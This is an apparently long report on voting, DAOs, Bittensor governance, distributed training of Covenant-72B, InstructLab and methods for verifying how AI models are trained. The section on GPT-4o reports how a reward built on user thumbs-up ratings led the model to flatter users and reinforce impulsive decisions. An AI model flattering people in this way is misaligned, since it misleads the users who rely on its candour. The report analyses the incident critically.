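Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, tested quadratic voting in these easier conditions on Inclusive.AI, a platform from one of the teams in OpenAI's 2023 grant programme. The platform gave each participant a single wallet. The 114 participants, all US residents who used generative AI, looked at GPT-4's interpretation of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate and discussed it with a chatbot and each other. They then had 48 hours to vote on how to improve such interpretations.

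The system randomly assigned each participant to quadratic or weighted voting. It either gave everyone in a group the same number of tokens or gave 20% of the members 80% of the tokens, as in the example above. Participants divided their tokens among four options.

| Group | People | Rating of the process (out of 5) | More specific facts | Analysis of speakers' emotions | User feedback loop | Keep the current model |
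|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 29 | 3.89 | 43% | 26% | 15% | 8% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 30 | 4.17 | 33% | 31% | 22% | 12% |
| Weighted, equal | 27 | 3.96 | 39% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 28 | 3.93 | 40% | 24% | 19% | 14% |

The last four columns show the average share of tokens people gave to each option. Some rows add up to noticeably less than 100%, perhaps because some participants didn't use all their tokens. The option for more specific facts received the largest average share in every group. These averages count everyone equally, no matter how many tokens they had, so they show what participants wanted but not which option would have won under each rule.

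Sharma and colleagues report that quadratic voting and equal tokens each made participants trust the process more and worry less about unexpected outcomes. The estimated effects were 0.48 points for quadratic voting (p = 0.013) and 0.40 for equal tokens (p = 0.038). A further test suggests that most of the benefit came from combining the two. Equal tokens also raised ratings of political equality by 0.81 points.

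Oddly, the group with quadratic voting and unequal tokens gave the process the highest overall rating. The four groups' ratings differ by less than 0.3 points and no group had more than 30 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Sharma and colleagues also say that quadratic voting gave marginalised participants much more influence than one person, one vote would have, but none of the groups used one person, one vote.

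Nobody changed a model as a result of the vote, and some participants doubted that developers would act on it. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about which votes people find fair, but none about whether the votes improve a model.

### Turnout and concentration

Votes in real DAOs are more concentrated than in the 100-person example, where the ten largest holders have 40% of the tokens. Madhwal and colleagues examined 54 DAOs on 5 October 2026 and had data on individual delegates for 52 of them.

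| Measure | Median |
|---|---|
| Largest delegate's share of delegated votes | 42% |
| Ten largest delegates' share of delegated votes | 98% |
| Delegates needed to reach half of all delegated votes | 2 |
| Share of all tokens used in recent votes | 4.3% |

A quorum is meant to stop a tiny minority from deciding for everyone. Madhwal and colleagues were able to compare the quorum with delegates' votes in 38 DAOs. In 24 of them, the largest delegate had enough votes to reach the quorum alone, though that delegate could still lose if others voted against the proposal. In 11 others, the quorum was higher than the total number of delegated votes, so no proposal could pass until people delegated more.

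Only 25 of the 54 DAOs had completed a vote in the previous year, and including the inactive ones could have distorted the results. The quorum finding seems to hold without them, since the largest delegate could reach the quorum alone in 14 of the 23 active DAOs with usable data. The data cover accounts rather than people, so real concentration is higher if one person controls several delegates.

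Earlier research found similar patterns. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 342 DAOs in which participation averaged 6.3%. Voters who each held more than 5% of the vote on a proposal together held 76.2% of the voting power. In a separate study of 872 DAOs, insiders such as developers and administrators had enough votes on average to decide the outcome alone in about 7.5% of the organisations.

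In a working paper for the European Central Bank, Naeem (2026) traced around half or more of the tokens at four financial DAOs to the projects themselves or to exchanges, and could not identify many of the leading delegates. The data were from late 2022 and mid-2023, according to The Defiant's *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim*.

Growth doesn't seem to make voting power less concentrated. Among 28 DAOs with suitable price data, Madhwal and colleagues found that those with a higher market value had more token holders and delegates, but their votes weren't clearly less concentrated. A DAO governing a chatbot could therefore attract a million of its users while two delegates still made the decisions.

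Low turnout is a bigger problem for a DAO that claims to speak for the people a model affects than for one that votes on matters like lending fees, where many holders bought their tokens as an investment and may be happy to leave the details to others.

### Vana and Botto

Token holders vote in both Vana and Botto, but on different parts of AI development. Vana is a blockchain network on which people pool personal data and offer it for AI training. In 2024, for example, Reddit users formed a pool from copies of their account data. Contributors receive tokens that let them vote on how the pool's data is used and share in any income.

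These votes can change which data a developer can train on and at what price. They don't set the model's objective or decide on its release, unless the pool makes such control a condition of access. In 2025, Vana and the company Flower AI worked on Collective-1, a 7-billion-parameter language model, using distributed training and data from Vana's users. Training on many computers didn't in itself give those users a vote on how the model should behave.

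If members can trade a pool's tokens, control can also shift away from the people who supplied the data. A contributor who sells their tokens loses their vote while their data stays in the pool, and the buyer gains a vote over other people's messages. Te Hiku Media avoids this problem because it looks after Māori recordings as a guardian, and nobody can buy a share of that authority.

Botto's votes have a more direct effect on what an AI system produces. Botto is an image-making system that the artist Mario Klingemann and a group of software developers launched in 2021. Each week, people who have staked its tokens vote on a selection of new images, and the winner goes to auction. The votes also influence the written prompts that produce new images and train a "taste model", which predicts what voters will like and helps choose the images they see next.

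Botto's votes work as preference feedback, and people who hold more tokens have more influence. The votes change the prompts and the selection of images but don't retrain the underlying image generators, some of which, such as Stable Diffusion, came from other organisations. Token holders can also vote on changes to the system, but developers have to implement them.

The taste model could also narrow the range of images over time, because voters can't support an unusual image that it has filtered out. Since token holders have a financial interest in the project, they may favour images that will sell over images they like. An easy way to test the effect of token weighting would be to train a second taste model on the same votes, counting every voter equally, and see whether the two models choose different images.

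In other blockchain projects, token holders mostly vote on the network around the models. Bittensor, which rewards people with tokens for AI work, uses token-weighted voting to help run its network. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes Modulus Labs and Giza, which check the output of AI models, as exploring DAOs only for technical settings, not for the models themselves.

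### What a blockchain adds to a vote

Allen and colleagues point out that none of these voting rules requires a blockchain. A cooperative could run quadratic voting on an ordinary website and check its members' identities itself. The case for a blockchain therefore depends mainly on its public record and automatic execution.

A permanent record of which principles members approved for a model, and when they changed them, could make it harder for a developer to rewrite that history. But Anthropic published the votes from its constitutional exercise without a blockchain, and an organiser can guard against tampering by giving copies to several independent bodies. A blockchain is more useful when participants can't agree on any bodies to trust. With or without one, the record shows how people voted but not whether anyone changed the model.

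When everyone can see how an account voted, vote buyers can also check that they got what they paid for, and employers or friends can pressure voters. Ordinary elections use secret ballots partly for this reason. Some DAOs have begun to offer private voting, but Allen and colleagues warn that careless versions can still reveal how people voted.

Automatic execution is more distinctive, though its value depends on what members are deciding.

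| Approved decision | What a blockchain program can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for new training data | Transfer the tokens | Supply the data and check its quality |
| Let a developer use a data pool | Record the permission and collect payment | Keep to the terms after receiving the data |
| Adopt a new constitution | Record the approved text | Train the model on it |
| Withdraw a model update | Stop future payments to the developer | Restore the earlier version |

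A program could also take a developer's stake if the developer failed to prove that training had followed the vote, but methods of proof are not yet good enough for the most advanced models.

Many DAOs don't execute their decisions automatically even when they could. Their members vote for free on a platform called Snapshot, and trusted people often control the treasury. Voting on Snapshot is close to voting on an ordinary website and has similar risks. Balietti and colleagues warn that a DAO may not honour such a vote and that the platform's database isn't tamper-proof.

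Investors may prefer automatic execution. *QOC DAO* (2025) cites a finding by Bellavitis and Momtaz that DAOs had significantly lower valuations if they voted off the blockchain without automatic execution. But those DAOs may have differed in other ways, and a higher valuation doesn't mean better decisions. After accounting for Bitcoin's price, Madhwal and colleagues found that measures of how a DAO distributes votes explained almost none of the monthly variation in token returns.

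For a model on a company's own servers, a contract would probably be more effective than a blockchain. The company could give an outside body a legal right to veto updates, and a court could order the company to withdraw a model, which a blockchain program can't do. Going to court is slow and expensive, and a contract needs identifiable parties, so a DAO may still suit strangers in different countries who want to manage shared funds. Either way, the developer has to agree first, and Allen and colleagues see little commercial reason for established AI companies to give up control unless regulators or competitors push them to.

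## Bittensor and the dispute over who controls it

Supporters of Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in tokens for AI work, promise that no single person or company controls it. In April 2026 the company behind its best-known model left the network and called that promise a lie. Much of the dispute concerns written rules, so outsiders can check parts of it.

The network's token, TAO, has a supply cap of 21 million. The rate at which the network creates new TAO halved for the first time on 15 December 2025, according to Weiss's *Bittensor, the AI-linked cryptocurrency founded by a former Google engineer, just halved* (2025). New tokens go to separate projects called subnets, each a market for one kind of work, such as answering prompts, storing files or training a model. Bittensor's *Root Reborn* (2026) counts 128 subnets in July 2026.

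### Roles and rewards

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, describe four roles and the way a subnet's new tokens were divided between them.

| Role | What they do | What they earned |
|---|---|---|
| Subnet owner | Writes the rules, including what miners must do and how validators score them | 18% |
| Miners | Do the work | 41%, divided according to their scores |
| Validators | Score the miners | 41%, with more for those who have more stake or agree with the majority |
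| Delegators | Put their tokens behind a validator | Part of that validator's earnings, after a commission |

If a validator earns 100 TAO and charges 20% commission, a delegator who supplied a tenth of its stake gets 8 TAO. According to Bittensor's *Releases*, owners have been able to change the split once a week since October 2026. They can take up to 33% but must leave miners at least 33%.

Validators often disagree about a miner, and some may have a financial interest in its success. Bittensor combines their scores using a rule called Yuma Consensus. Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the miners. For each miner, the program finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake matched or exceeded, which is roughly a median weighted by stake. It then lowers any higher score to that level.

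Suppose three validators have 60, 25 and 15 units of stake. They give miner A scores of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7, and give the rest of their scores to miner B. The two validators who gave A 0.7 hold only 40% of the stake, so the program cuts both of those scores to 0.2.

| Validator's stake | Score for A | After clipping | Score for B | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
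| 25 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 15 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average weighted by stake | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Share of miners' rewards | 40% | 25% | 60% | 75% |

Clipping brings the result close to the largest validator's preference of 20% for A and 80% for B. If that validator had only 45 units and the other two had 55 between them, the program would clip B's score instead, and A's share would rise to about 61%. A small change in stake can change the result a lot if it shifts the majority.

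Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* confirms that this was still the rule in November 2026. Validators also lose money for scoring above the consensus. In the example, the two smaller validators would eventually earn 70% of the validator rewards linked to miner A with no penalty, but only 40%, their share of the stake, under the full penalty. The penalty discourages validators from inflating the scores of miners they own. It also discourages an honest validator from giving a high score to a miner that the majority has underrated, although the rules partly offset this by rewarding validators who back a promising miner early.

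According to the documentation, the rule works only if honest validators hold most of the stake. Its protection also weakens when honest validators disagree. In Bittensor's simulations, honest validators with 60% of the stake could keep that share if they gave at least 60% of their scores to honest miners and their scores didn't vary. When scores varied by 40% of the average, they had to give honest miners at least 73%. Disagreement is likely in AI work, since people often differ about which answer is better.

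Subnet owners can't change the 50% threshold, called *kappa*; only whoever controls the whole Bittensor network can. Subnets could choose to adopt an upcoming alternative called Null Consensus, which would base miners' rewards on the scores of the validator with the most stake. In the example, the scores of the validator with 60 units would then determine the rewards alone.

### Who holds the stake

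Lui and Sun studied how few people would need to cooperate to control a subnet's scores. They collected daily records from March 2023 to 12 February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets active at the time. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets were enough for a majority.

These figures somewhat overstate the concentration of power, because most of the wallets belonged to miners, and only validators' stake counts in scoring. Among validators alone, the top 1% still held a median of 66% of the stake. Some of that stake belonged to delegators, but the validators decided how to score with it. Concentration was lower in older subnets and in those with more wallets, whereas growth made no clear difference in the DAOs that Madhwal and colleagues studied.

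Lui and Sun also found that stake predicted earnings much better than performance did. Among miners, the correlation between stake and reward was about 0.5 to 0.8 in most subnets, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between performance and reward. However, they measured a miner's performance by its "trust" score, which depends on whether validators agree. Bittensor defines trust as the fraction of a miner's score left after clipping. In the example above, A would have a trust score of 0.5 and B would have 1, only because the largest validator preferred B. The study is therefore weaker evidence that good work goes unrewarded, though it is still good evidence that stake brings rewards.

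One of their proposals is to ignore any stake above the amount held by the wallet at the 88th percentile. In their data, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. A large holder could get around the cap by splitting tokens between wallets, which is also a weakness of quadratic voting.

Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, so they may have an interest in finding fault with Bittensor, but they used public blockchain data, so others can check their results. A bigger limitation is that their data end on 12 February 2025, the day before a major redesign. Until then, the 64 largest validators decided how much new TAO each subnet received. Since the redesign, the amount has depended on the market for each subnet's own alpha token. Lui and Sun expected this change to affect decentralisation substantially, so their figures can't show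 how concentrated Bittensor is in late 2026.

### Training Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is a 72-billion-parameter language model that strangers trained together over the internet. The company Covenant AI organised the work with two researchers from the Canadian institute Mila on Bittensor's Subnet 3, known as Templar. Earlier projects of this kind, such as the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1, admitted only approved participants. Covenant AI let anyone join or leave, though it expected participants to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which few individuals can afford.

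Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a cycle that lasted a little over 20 minutes:

1. Each participant trains a copy of the current model on assigned data for 30 steps.
2. The participant's computer works out how the weights have changed and keeps only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096. It carries the rest over to later rounds, so they aren't lost.
3. The participant uploads the compressed changes to online storage.
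4. A validator checks the uploads and selects up to 20 of them.
5. Every participant downloads the selected changes and applies their average, so all the copies match again.

The compression makes this possible over an ordinary connection. Each of the 64 changes takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so all 64 take 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 as 32-bit numbers would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. With 20 participants, sharing the changes took around 70 seconds per round, so the processors spent about 94.5% of their time training.

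The checking system, Gauntlet, has to catch people who want the reward without doing the work. The validator applies a participant's changes to the model and measures whether the model gets better at predicting small samples of text. It compares the improvement on the participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data. Someone who copies another participant's upload will probably improve the model less on their own assigned data than on other data, and Gauntlet gives them a negative score. The validator can test only some participants thoroughly each round, so it also keeps a running ranking and does quick checks on everyone. The system also rescales unusually large changes to stop one participant from dominating the average.

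On average, 24.4 participants submitted work in each round, and the validator used 16.9 of the submissions. At least 70 different network identities contributed over the run. Lidin and colleagues call this a minimum for the number of participants because an identity can change hands, but it could overstate the number if one operator held several identities.

The finished model performed about as well as two older models of similar size that companies or research groups had trained in data centres.

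| Test | Covenant-72B | INTELLECT-1 | LLM360 K2 (65B) | Llama 2 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1% | 32.7% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.8% | 44.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 80.6% | 70.3% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9% | 63.3% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

This is a substantial technical achievement, especially since Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as much text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and by 2026 the leading models were far ahead of it. After fine-tuning, Covenant-72B followed instructions better than the chat versions of K2 and Llama 2 but did worse than K2 on school mathematics (63.9% against 79.0%). The models were also trained on different data, so the scores don't isolate the effect of training over the internet.

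Participants supplied the computing power, but Lidin and colleagues made the decisions about the model. They chose a public collection of English web text for most of the training, and a mixture of instructions, code, mathematics and other material for the end. They also chose the training objective, predicting the next token, and changed the learning rate when progress slowed. Fewer people took part than they had planned, so they extended one phase of training. The team then fine-tuned the model without the network.

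Gauntlet in effect enforced these choices. If a participant had trained on Swahili text because they thought the model needed more of it, the validator would probably have rejected the resulting changes, since they would have done little to improve the model's performance on the assigned data. Participants could leave, but they had no vote on the data, the objective or the release. Lidin and colleagues describe participation in the project as "fully democratized", which is true only of who could contribute computing. The team did release the weights under a licence that lets anyone adapt them.

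### Covenant AI leaves

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI founder Sam Dare announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) quotes Dare's complaint that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves "maintains effective control" over the three people who approve network upgrades. Dare also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant AI because it had grown too big to manage.

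Steeves replied the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) sets out his answers.

| Dare's allegation | Steeves's answer |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended payments of new tokens to Covenant AI's subnets. | He has no power to do this. He sold some of his tokens in the subnets, which affected their payments as any holder's sale would. |
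| He took away the team's power to moderate its own channels. | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting what he considered honest criticism, then restored the ability. |
| He withdrew support for the subnets' infrastructure without consulting anyone. | He wasn't sure what this meant. |
| He put pressure on the company with large, visible token sales during disagreements. | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and he had a right to trade. |
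| He controls the group that approves upgrades. | He didn't address this. |

The first allegation and its denial conflict less than they appear to, because a subnet's income depends on the price of its token, and anyone with a large holding can reduce that income by selling, without any special privilege. Steeves said he sold because the three subnets weren't running and were destroying nearly all the tokens meant for miners. Blockchain records could show the size and timing of his sales if someone identified all his wallets, but they can't show whether he meant the sales as punishment.

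Steeves's statement that he can't suspend payments is harder to assess. An ordinary token holder can't, but the people who approve upgrades can change the payment rules for the whole network. His denial is therefore fully convincing only if he doesn't control those people, and he didn't answer the allegation that he does.

Steeves and Dare had worked closely together, and both helped write the paper that introduced Gauntlet. TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* quotes Will Squires, whose company runs three other subnets, as saying that Steeves funded Templar, wrote its first reward system and hired its first staff. Squires took Steeves's side. He knew both men, but his business depends on Bittensor, so he isn't neutral.

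TAO fell 15% within two hours of the announcement, from $338 to $285. Covenant AI also sold tokens. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* puts the sale at about 37,000 TAO, worth around $10.2 million, and reports that the company shut down all three of its subnets. BlockEden.xyz sells blockchain services, but Alliance News' *Astrid Intelligence positive despite Bittensor volatility* (2026) gives its account some support. In that article, an investment company describes a "prominent subnet operator" selling a large part of its holdings.

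Neither the people who had trained Covenant-72B nor the holders of the subnets' tokens voted on the departure. Some users complained that Covenant AI had not warned its community. The departure didn't change the model, because the company had already published the weights. Dare said the team would continue its work on distributed training elsewhere.

### Ownership through locked tokens

On the evening of the announcement, Steeves proposed requiring teams to lock up tokens to keep a subnet. Investors would then see in advance if an owner was preparing to leave, and could support another team. This plan took effect in July 2026, when Arbos (2026) announced in *The V431 Upgrade* that subnet ownership was now "contestable".

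Anyone can lock a subnet's tokens in support of a candidate, and the lock gradually builds up a score called conviction. If the tokens stay locked indefinitely, the score after t days is approximately

locked tokens × (1 − e^(−t/43)).

The score therefore reaches about 63% of the locked amount after 43 days and 86% after 86 days. By default, tokens unlock gradually and the score eventually falls. An owner's score equals the full locked amount immediately.

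At first, a subnet more than a year old could change hands once everyone's conviction added up to 10% of its tokens. The candidate with the most conviction then became the owner. An owner who locked tokens in self-defence therefore also helped a challenger reach the 10%. Suppose 6 million tokens count towards the threshold, and the owner has a conviction score of 250,000, a challenger has 300,000 and an unrelated candidate has 60,000. The total is just over 10%, so the challenger takes the subnet with a score equal to only 5% of the tokens.

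Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) describes a stricter rule, introduced in August. A challenger's own score must now exceed both the owner's score and 18% of eligible tokens. In the worked example in Bittensor's *Conviction locks*, a challenger locks 1.2 million of 6 million eligible tokens and needs a score above 1.08 million, which by the formula takes about 100 days to reach. An owner with 250,000 tokens locked could keep the subnet by locking another 950,000 at any time before then.

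The change more than doubled the median cost of a takeover, from 1,765 TAO to 3,915 TAO (roughly $740,000 at July's price), according to Bittensor's calculations for the 88 subnets old enough to be taken over. The number of subnets that a challenger could take for under 1,000 TAO fell from 23 to 5. In August, each subnet's owner had the highest score on all 88.

Manifold Labs, a subnet developer, had expected roughly this in June. In *Conviction Will Be Quiet*, it predicted that the rule would mainly affect owners who were short of money, and that most subnets would keep the same owners. A challenger who did win might not gain much. Validators could refuse to cooperate with a hostile new owner, who would then have the owner's key but no working subnet, according to TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade* (Const is Steeves's online name).

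Locked-token ownership addresses the problem Covenant AI caused by leaving, since a committed group can eventually take over a neglected subnet. It does much less about the problem Dare described, because an owner in a dispute with the people who control upgrades is no better protected than before and could now also lose the subnet. Miners who help train a model still get no say over it unless they also acquire and lock tokens.

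### Who approves upgrades in late 2026

As of mid-2026, upgrades to the network still depend on three keys, according to Bittensor's *Governance*. The keys belong to the Opentensor Foundation, which created TAO, and their holders are known as the Triumvirate. Token holders have no vote on upgrades. The network once had a senate of its largest stakeholders, but the developers have removed it from the software.

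This supports an important part of Dare's complaint. If one foundation's keyholders must approve every upgrade, the claim that no single entity controls Bittensor is false. But this doesn't prove that Steeves controls the keyholders. BlockEden.xyz reported in April that he had moved to an ordinary role in February and that nobody could override decisions made on the blockchain. The second claim conflicts with Bittensor's own documentation, which is better evidence about how upgrades work.

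RaoFoundation's *Runtime 452 (proposed)* shows the procedure for an upgrade in late August. An automated system had given one of the two approvals, and the upgrade was waiting for the Triumvirate to give the other. Anyone could compare the new software with the published code, which helps stop a keyholder from secretly substituting different code. But someone who dislikes what the code does can't block the upgrade. The two changes to the ownership threshold in August went through without a vote of token holders.

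Bittensor plans to share this power. Under the design in its governance documentation, about 20 selected community members could submit proposals. Two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve a proposal within seven days. It would then go to up to 32 reviewers, made up of the 16 leading subnet owners and the 16 validators with the most stake in the central network. They would have one to two days to respond. The proposal would take effect automatically unless at least 51% voted against it.

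With all 32 places filled, it would take 17 votes to block an upgrade. That would be real control, though it would depend on busy people reading technical proposals very quickly. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* acknowledges that until those places are filled, the review stage would be no check on the Triumvirate.

The handover has already taken longer than planned. In May, TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported that the handover would happen in the summer. In another interview, covered by TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search*, Steeves promised decentralised governance before the end of 2026. The plan was still not in operation in August, and Bittensor's release list on 11 November listed the handover as neither completed nor upcoming. The Triumvirate therefore probably still has the final say.

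Even if the plan goes ahead, the reviewers will come from the network's most valuable subnets and largest validators. Someone who spent months helping train a model like Covenant-72B would have no vote, and neither would the people who use it.

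## Carrying out and checking decisions about model updates

Members of a credit union might vote to require its chatbot to warn customers about serious flaws in their financial plans, even customers who are hoping for encouragement. Someone would then have to turn the decision into training material and train, test and release a new version. Whoever ran the computers could alter or ignore the decision at every stage.

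### From a vote to changed weights

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models behind ChatGPT. Staff first fine-tune a model on good answers written by people or by existing models. The model then writes its own answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether answers are accurate, are safe, follow OpenAI's written rules and please users. Staff decide how much each signal counts. They often test many small changes separately and then combine them into one update.

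The credit union's decision would enter this process as example answers, a reward for giving warnings, or both.

| Stage | What the operator does | How it could alter or ignore the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Writes the examples or the reward | Defines "serious" so narrowly that the chatbot hardly ever warns anyone |
| Training | Combines the new reward with the existing ones | Gives it so little weight that the others cancel it out |
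| Testing | Chooses the tests and the pass marks | Doesn't test for warnings, or ignores a poor result |
| Release | Decides when customers get the new version | Delays it, or gives it to only some customers |
| Operation | Writes the chatbot's standing instructions | Adds an instruction to be encouraging |
| Rollback | Keeps earlier versions and decides when to restore them | Restores the old version without asking, or refuses to when members want it back |

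An update can also fail when everyone involved means well. OpenAI acknowledges that training sometimes accidentally teaches a model to break a rule, and that no training covers every situation. A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. The credit union's chatbot might learn to add a warning whenever a customer mentions a loan, without considering the plan. Customers couldn't tell whether the operator had made a mistake or had never really tried, so members would need evidence about the training as well as the answers. OpenAI has published test scenarios that help check the answers. They cover as many of its rules as possible, but with only a few examples for each.

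Standing instructions are the easiest part to change, and changing them leaves no trace in the weights. OpenAI has publicly promised never to use them to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether it keeps this promise.

### InstructLab's reviewed contributions

InstructLab, which IBM and Red Hat launched in 2024, let people change a model by supplying material for it to learn from. Red Hat (2024) invited contributions on anything from facts about Beyoncé to professional law and said that contributors needed little technical experience. The process had five steps:

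1. A contributor wrote some example questions and answers and placed them in a tree of topics called the taxonomy. For factual knowledge, they also supplied a source document.
2. Reviewers checked the contribution by hand and could send it back. InstructLab's guide for reviewers included a label for topics that the project wouldn't accept.
3. A "teacher" model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, wrote many more examples in the same style and checked them.
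4. The project trained its own model on the results, first on knowledge and then on skills, mixing in some earlier material so that the model didn't forget it.
5. IBM published the new model, and the cycle was meant to start again.

Contributors could trace their own text through most of the process that produced the model's weights, which few other schemes allow. However, reviewers could reject contributors' text, and another company's AI model wrote much of the training data.

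The cycle seems to have produced only one model under this scheme. InstructLab's *Model Card for Granite-3.0-8b-lab-community* presents the 8-billion-parameter model as the first release in a community-driven series. InstructLab's Hugging Face page shows the team last updated the model in December 2024 and lists nothing newer. The model card gives no test scores, and so no evidence that the contributions improved the model, and it warns that the model had no safety training. Few people used the model, which had 178 downloads in a month according to its card and 20 according to the list of models, compared with about 9,400 for one of the project's older models.

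In September 2025, InstructLab announced that it would become mainly a toolkit for tuning models, and it has since archived the taxonomy. It said the main reason was easier maintenance. People had made about 1,300 copies of the taxonomy, which is normally the first step in proposing a change, so a lack of interest probably wasn't the whole problem.

The project left behind its data, starting model and training instructions, so anyone with suitable hardware could train one copy of the model with the community's contributions and another without, and see what difference the contributions made.

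### How ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter its users

ChatGPT's users can influence its models just by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people, encourage impulsive decisions and reinforce negative emotions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on these ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

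In a hypothetical example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Once ratings count for more than a third of the total, the flattering answer scores highest and training makes the model flatter people more often, even if nobody decided that it should.

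OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. The automatic tests gave good results but didn't measure flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

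Ratings are a poor substitute for deliberation because people rate one answer at a time, usually soon after reading it. Credit union members could sincerely vote for a chatbot that gives warnings and then click thumbs-down on every warning they receive. Someone may also give a high rating to encouragement for a rash decision and regret the decision a month later, when the rating is already part of the training data. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, concedes that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Users also didn't choose how much their ratings would count, so they had input into the update but no control over it.

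Deliberation alone might not have prevented the incident. OpenAI's written rules already discouraged flattery, but the company released the update anyway. It had no test for whether the model followed that rule, and no tester had the power to stop the release. Te Hiku Media's language specialists had that power and used it to delay a speech model that had scored well. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if users like the new version, but its own staff still decide whether to block it.

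It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Training the same update without the rating signal would show the effect of the ratings more clearly. Ratings are also useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other things, in the days after the release.

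### Re-running the training

Verifiable training would let outsiders check how a model was trained. The developer would first publish fingerprints of the data, the starting weights and the versions saved during training. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if the file changes, so outsiders could tell if the developer swapped a file later.

If a challenger repeats the training and gets a different result, the two sides can find the cause without a referee repeating the whole run. Allen and colleagues describe a search that starts by comparing fingerprints from the middle of the run. If they match, the disagreement lies in the second half, and if not, in the first. The search keeps halving the disputed part in this way, so for a run of a million steps, the two sides can find the first disputed step in about 20 comparisons. The referee then re-runs only that step.

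Rerunning a computation to check its result works well for ordinary programs, but two training runs often give different results even when nobody has cheated. Computers store most numbers in AI models in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest, so the order of addition can change the result. On a computer that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI processors split long sums into parts and combine them in an order that depends on the chip and the software, and sometimes differs between runs on the same machine. Each training step starts from the results of the previous one, so small differences can build up.

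One way to make results match across machines is to force every machine to add numbers in the same order, but this slows training. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) allows small differences instead. It is designed for organisations that pay another company to fine-tune a model, as a credit union might. The system first measures how much honest results vary across ten types of processor and sets a limit at three times that variation. After training, a committee repeats randomly chosen sections of the run and rejects any that differ by more than the limit.

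On Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, this added 14.3% to the computing, about a fifth of what an exact method added. None of the simulated cheating succeeded, including skipped data and an attack designed to stay within the limit. But the committee needs access to the training data, and most of its members have to be honest.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the developer's machines repeat a randomly chosen 1% or so of training steps while training is under way. A protected program records the results, along with a fingerprint of the weights after every step. If the developer opens its data to checkers, they can also find out whether it included a particular passage. A programmer who had opted out of BigCode's dataset could have used such a record to check whether BigCode had complied.

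Checking 1% of steps catches extensive cheating much more reliably than a single altered step. If each step is selected for checking independently, the chance of catching at least one of 100 altered steps is about 63%, and for 500 it is over 99%. The largest model tested had 2.02 billion parameters, and the checks slowed training by at most 19%. However, Liu and Sharma measured this over 100 million tokens, a ten-thousandth of the data used to train FlexOlmo's public model. The method also assumes that the developer can't forge or tamper with the protected program, even though it runs on the developer's own computers.

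### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a sealed area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor can sign a statement, called an attestation, that it ran a particular program on particular data. In an example from Allen and colleagues, several hospitals train a diagnostic model on pooled patient records. Each hospital checks the attestation before sending its records, and only the finished model leaves the sealed area. The program could also delete the records after training or limit which hospitals may use the model.

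Training inside a chip's sealed area is the most practical way to check every step, because it runs at close to normal speed, although moving large amounts of data in and out adds overhead. The main drawback is that everyone must trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from sealed areas, for example by observing a chip's timing or power use. It is unclear how large a model anyone has trained with a complete attestation.

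### Zero-knowledge proofs

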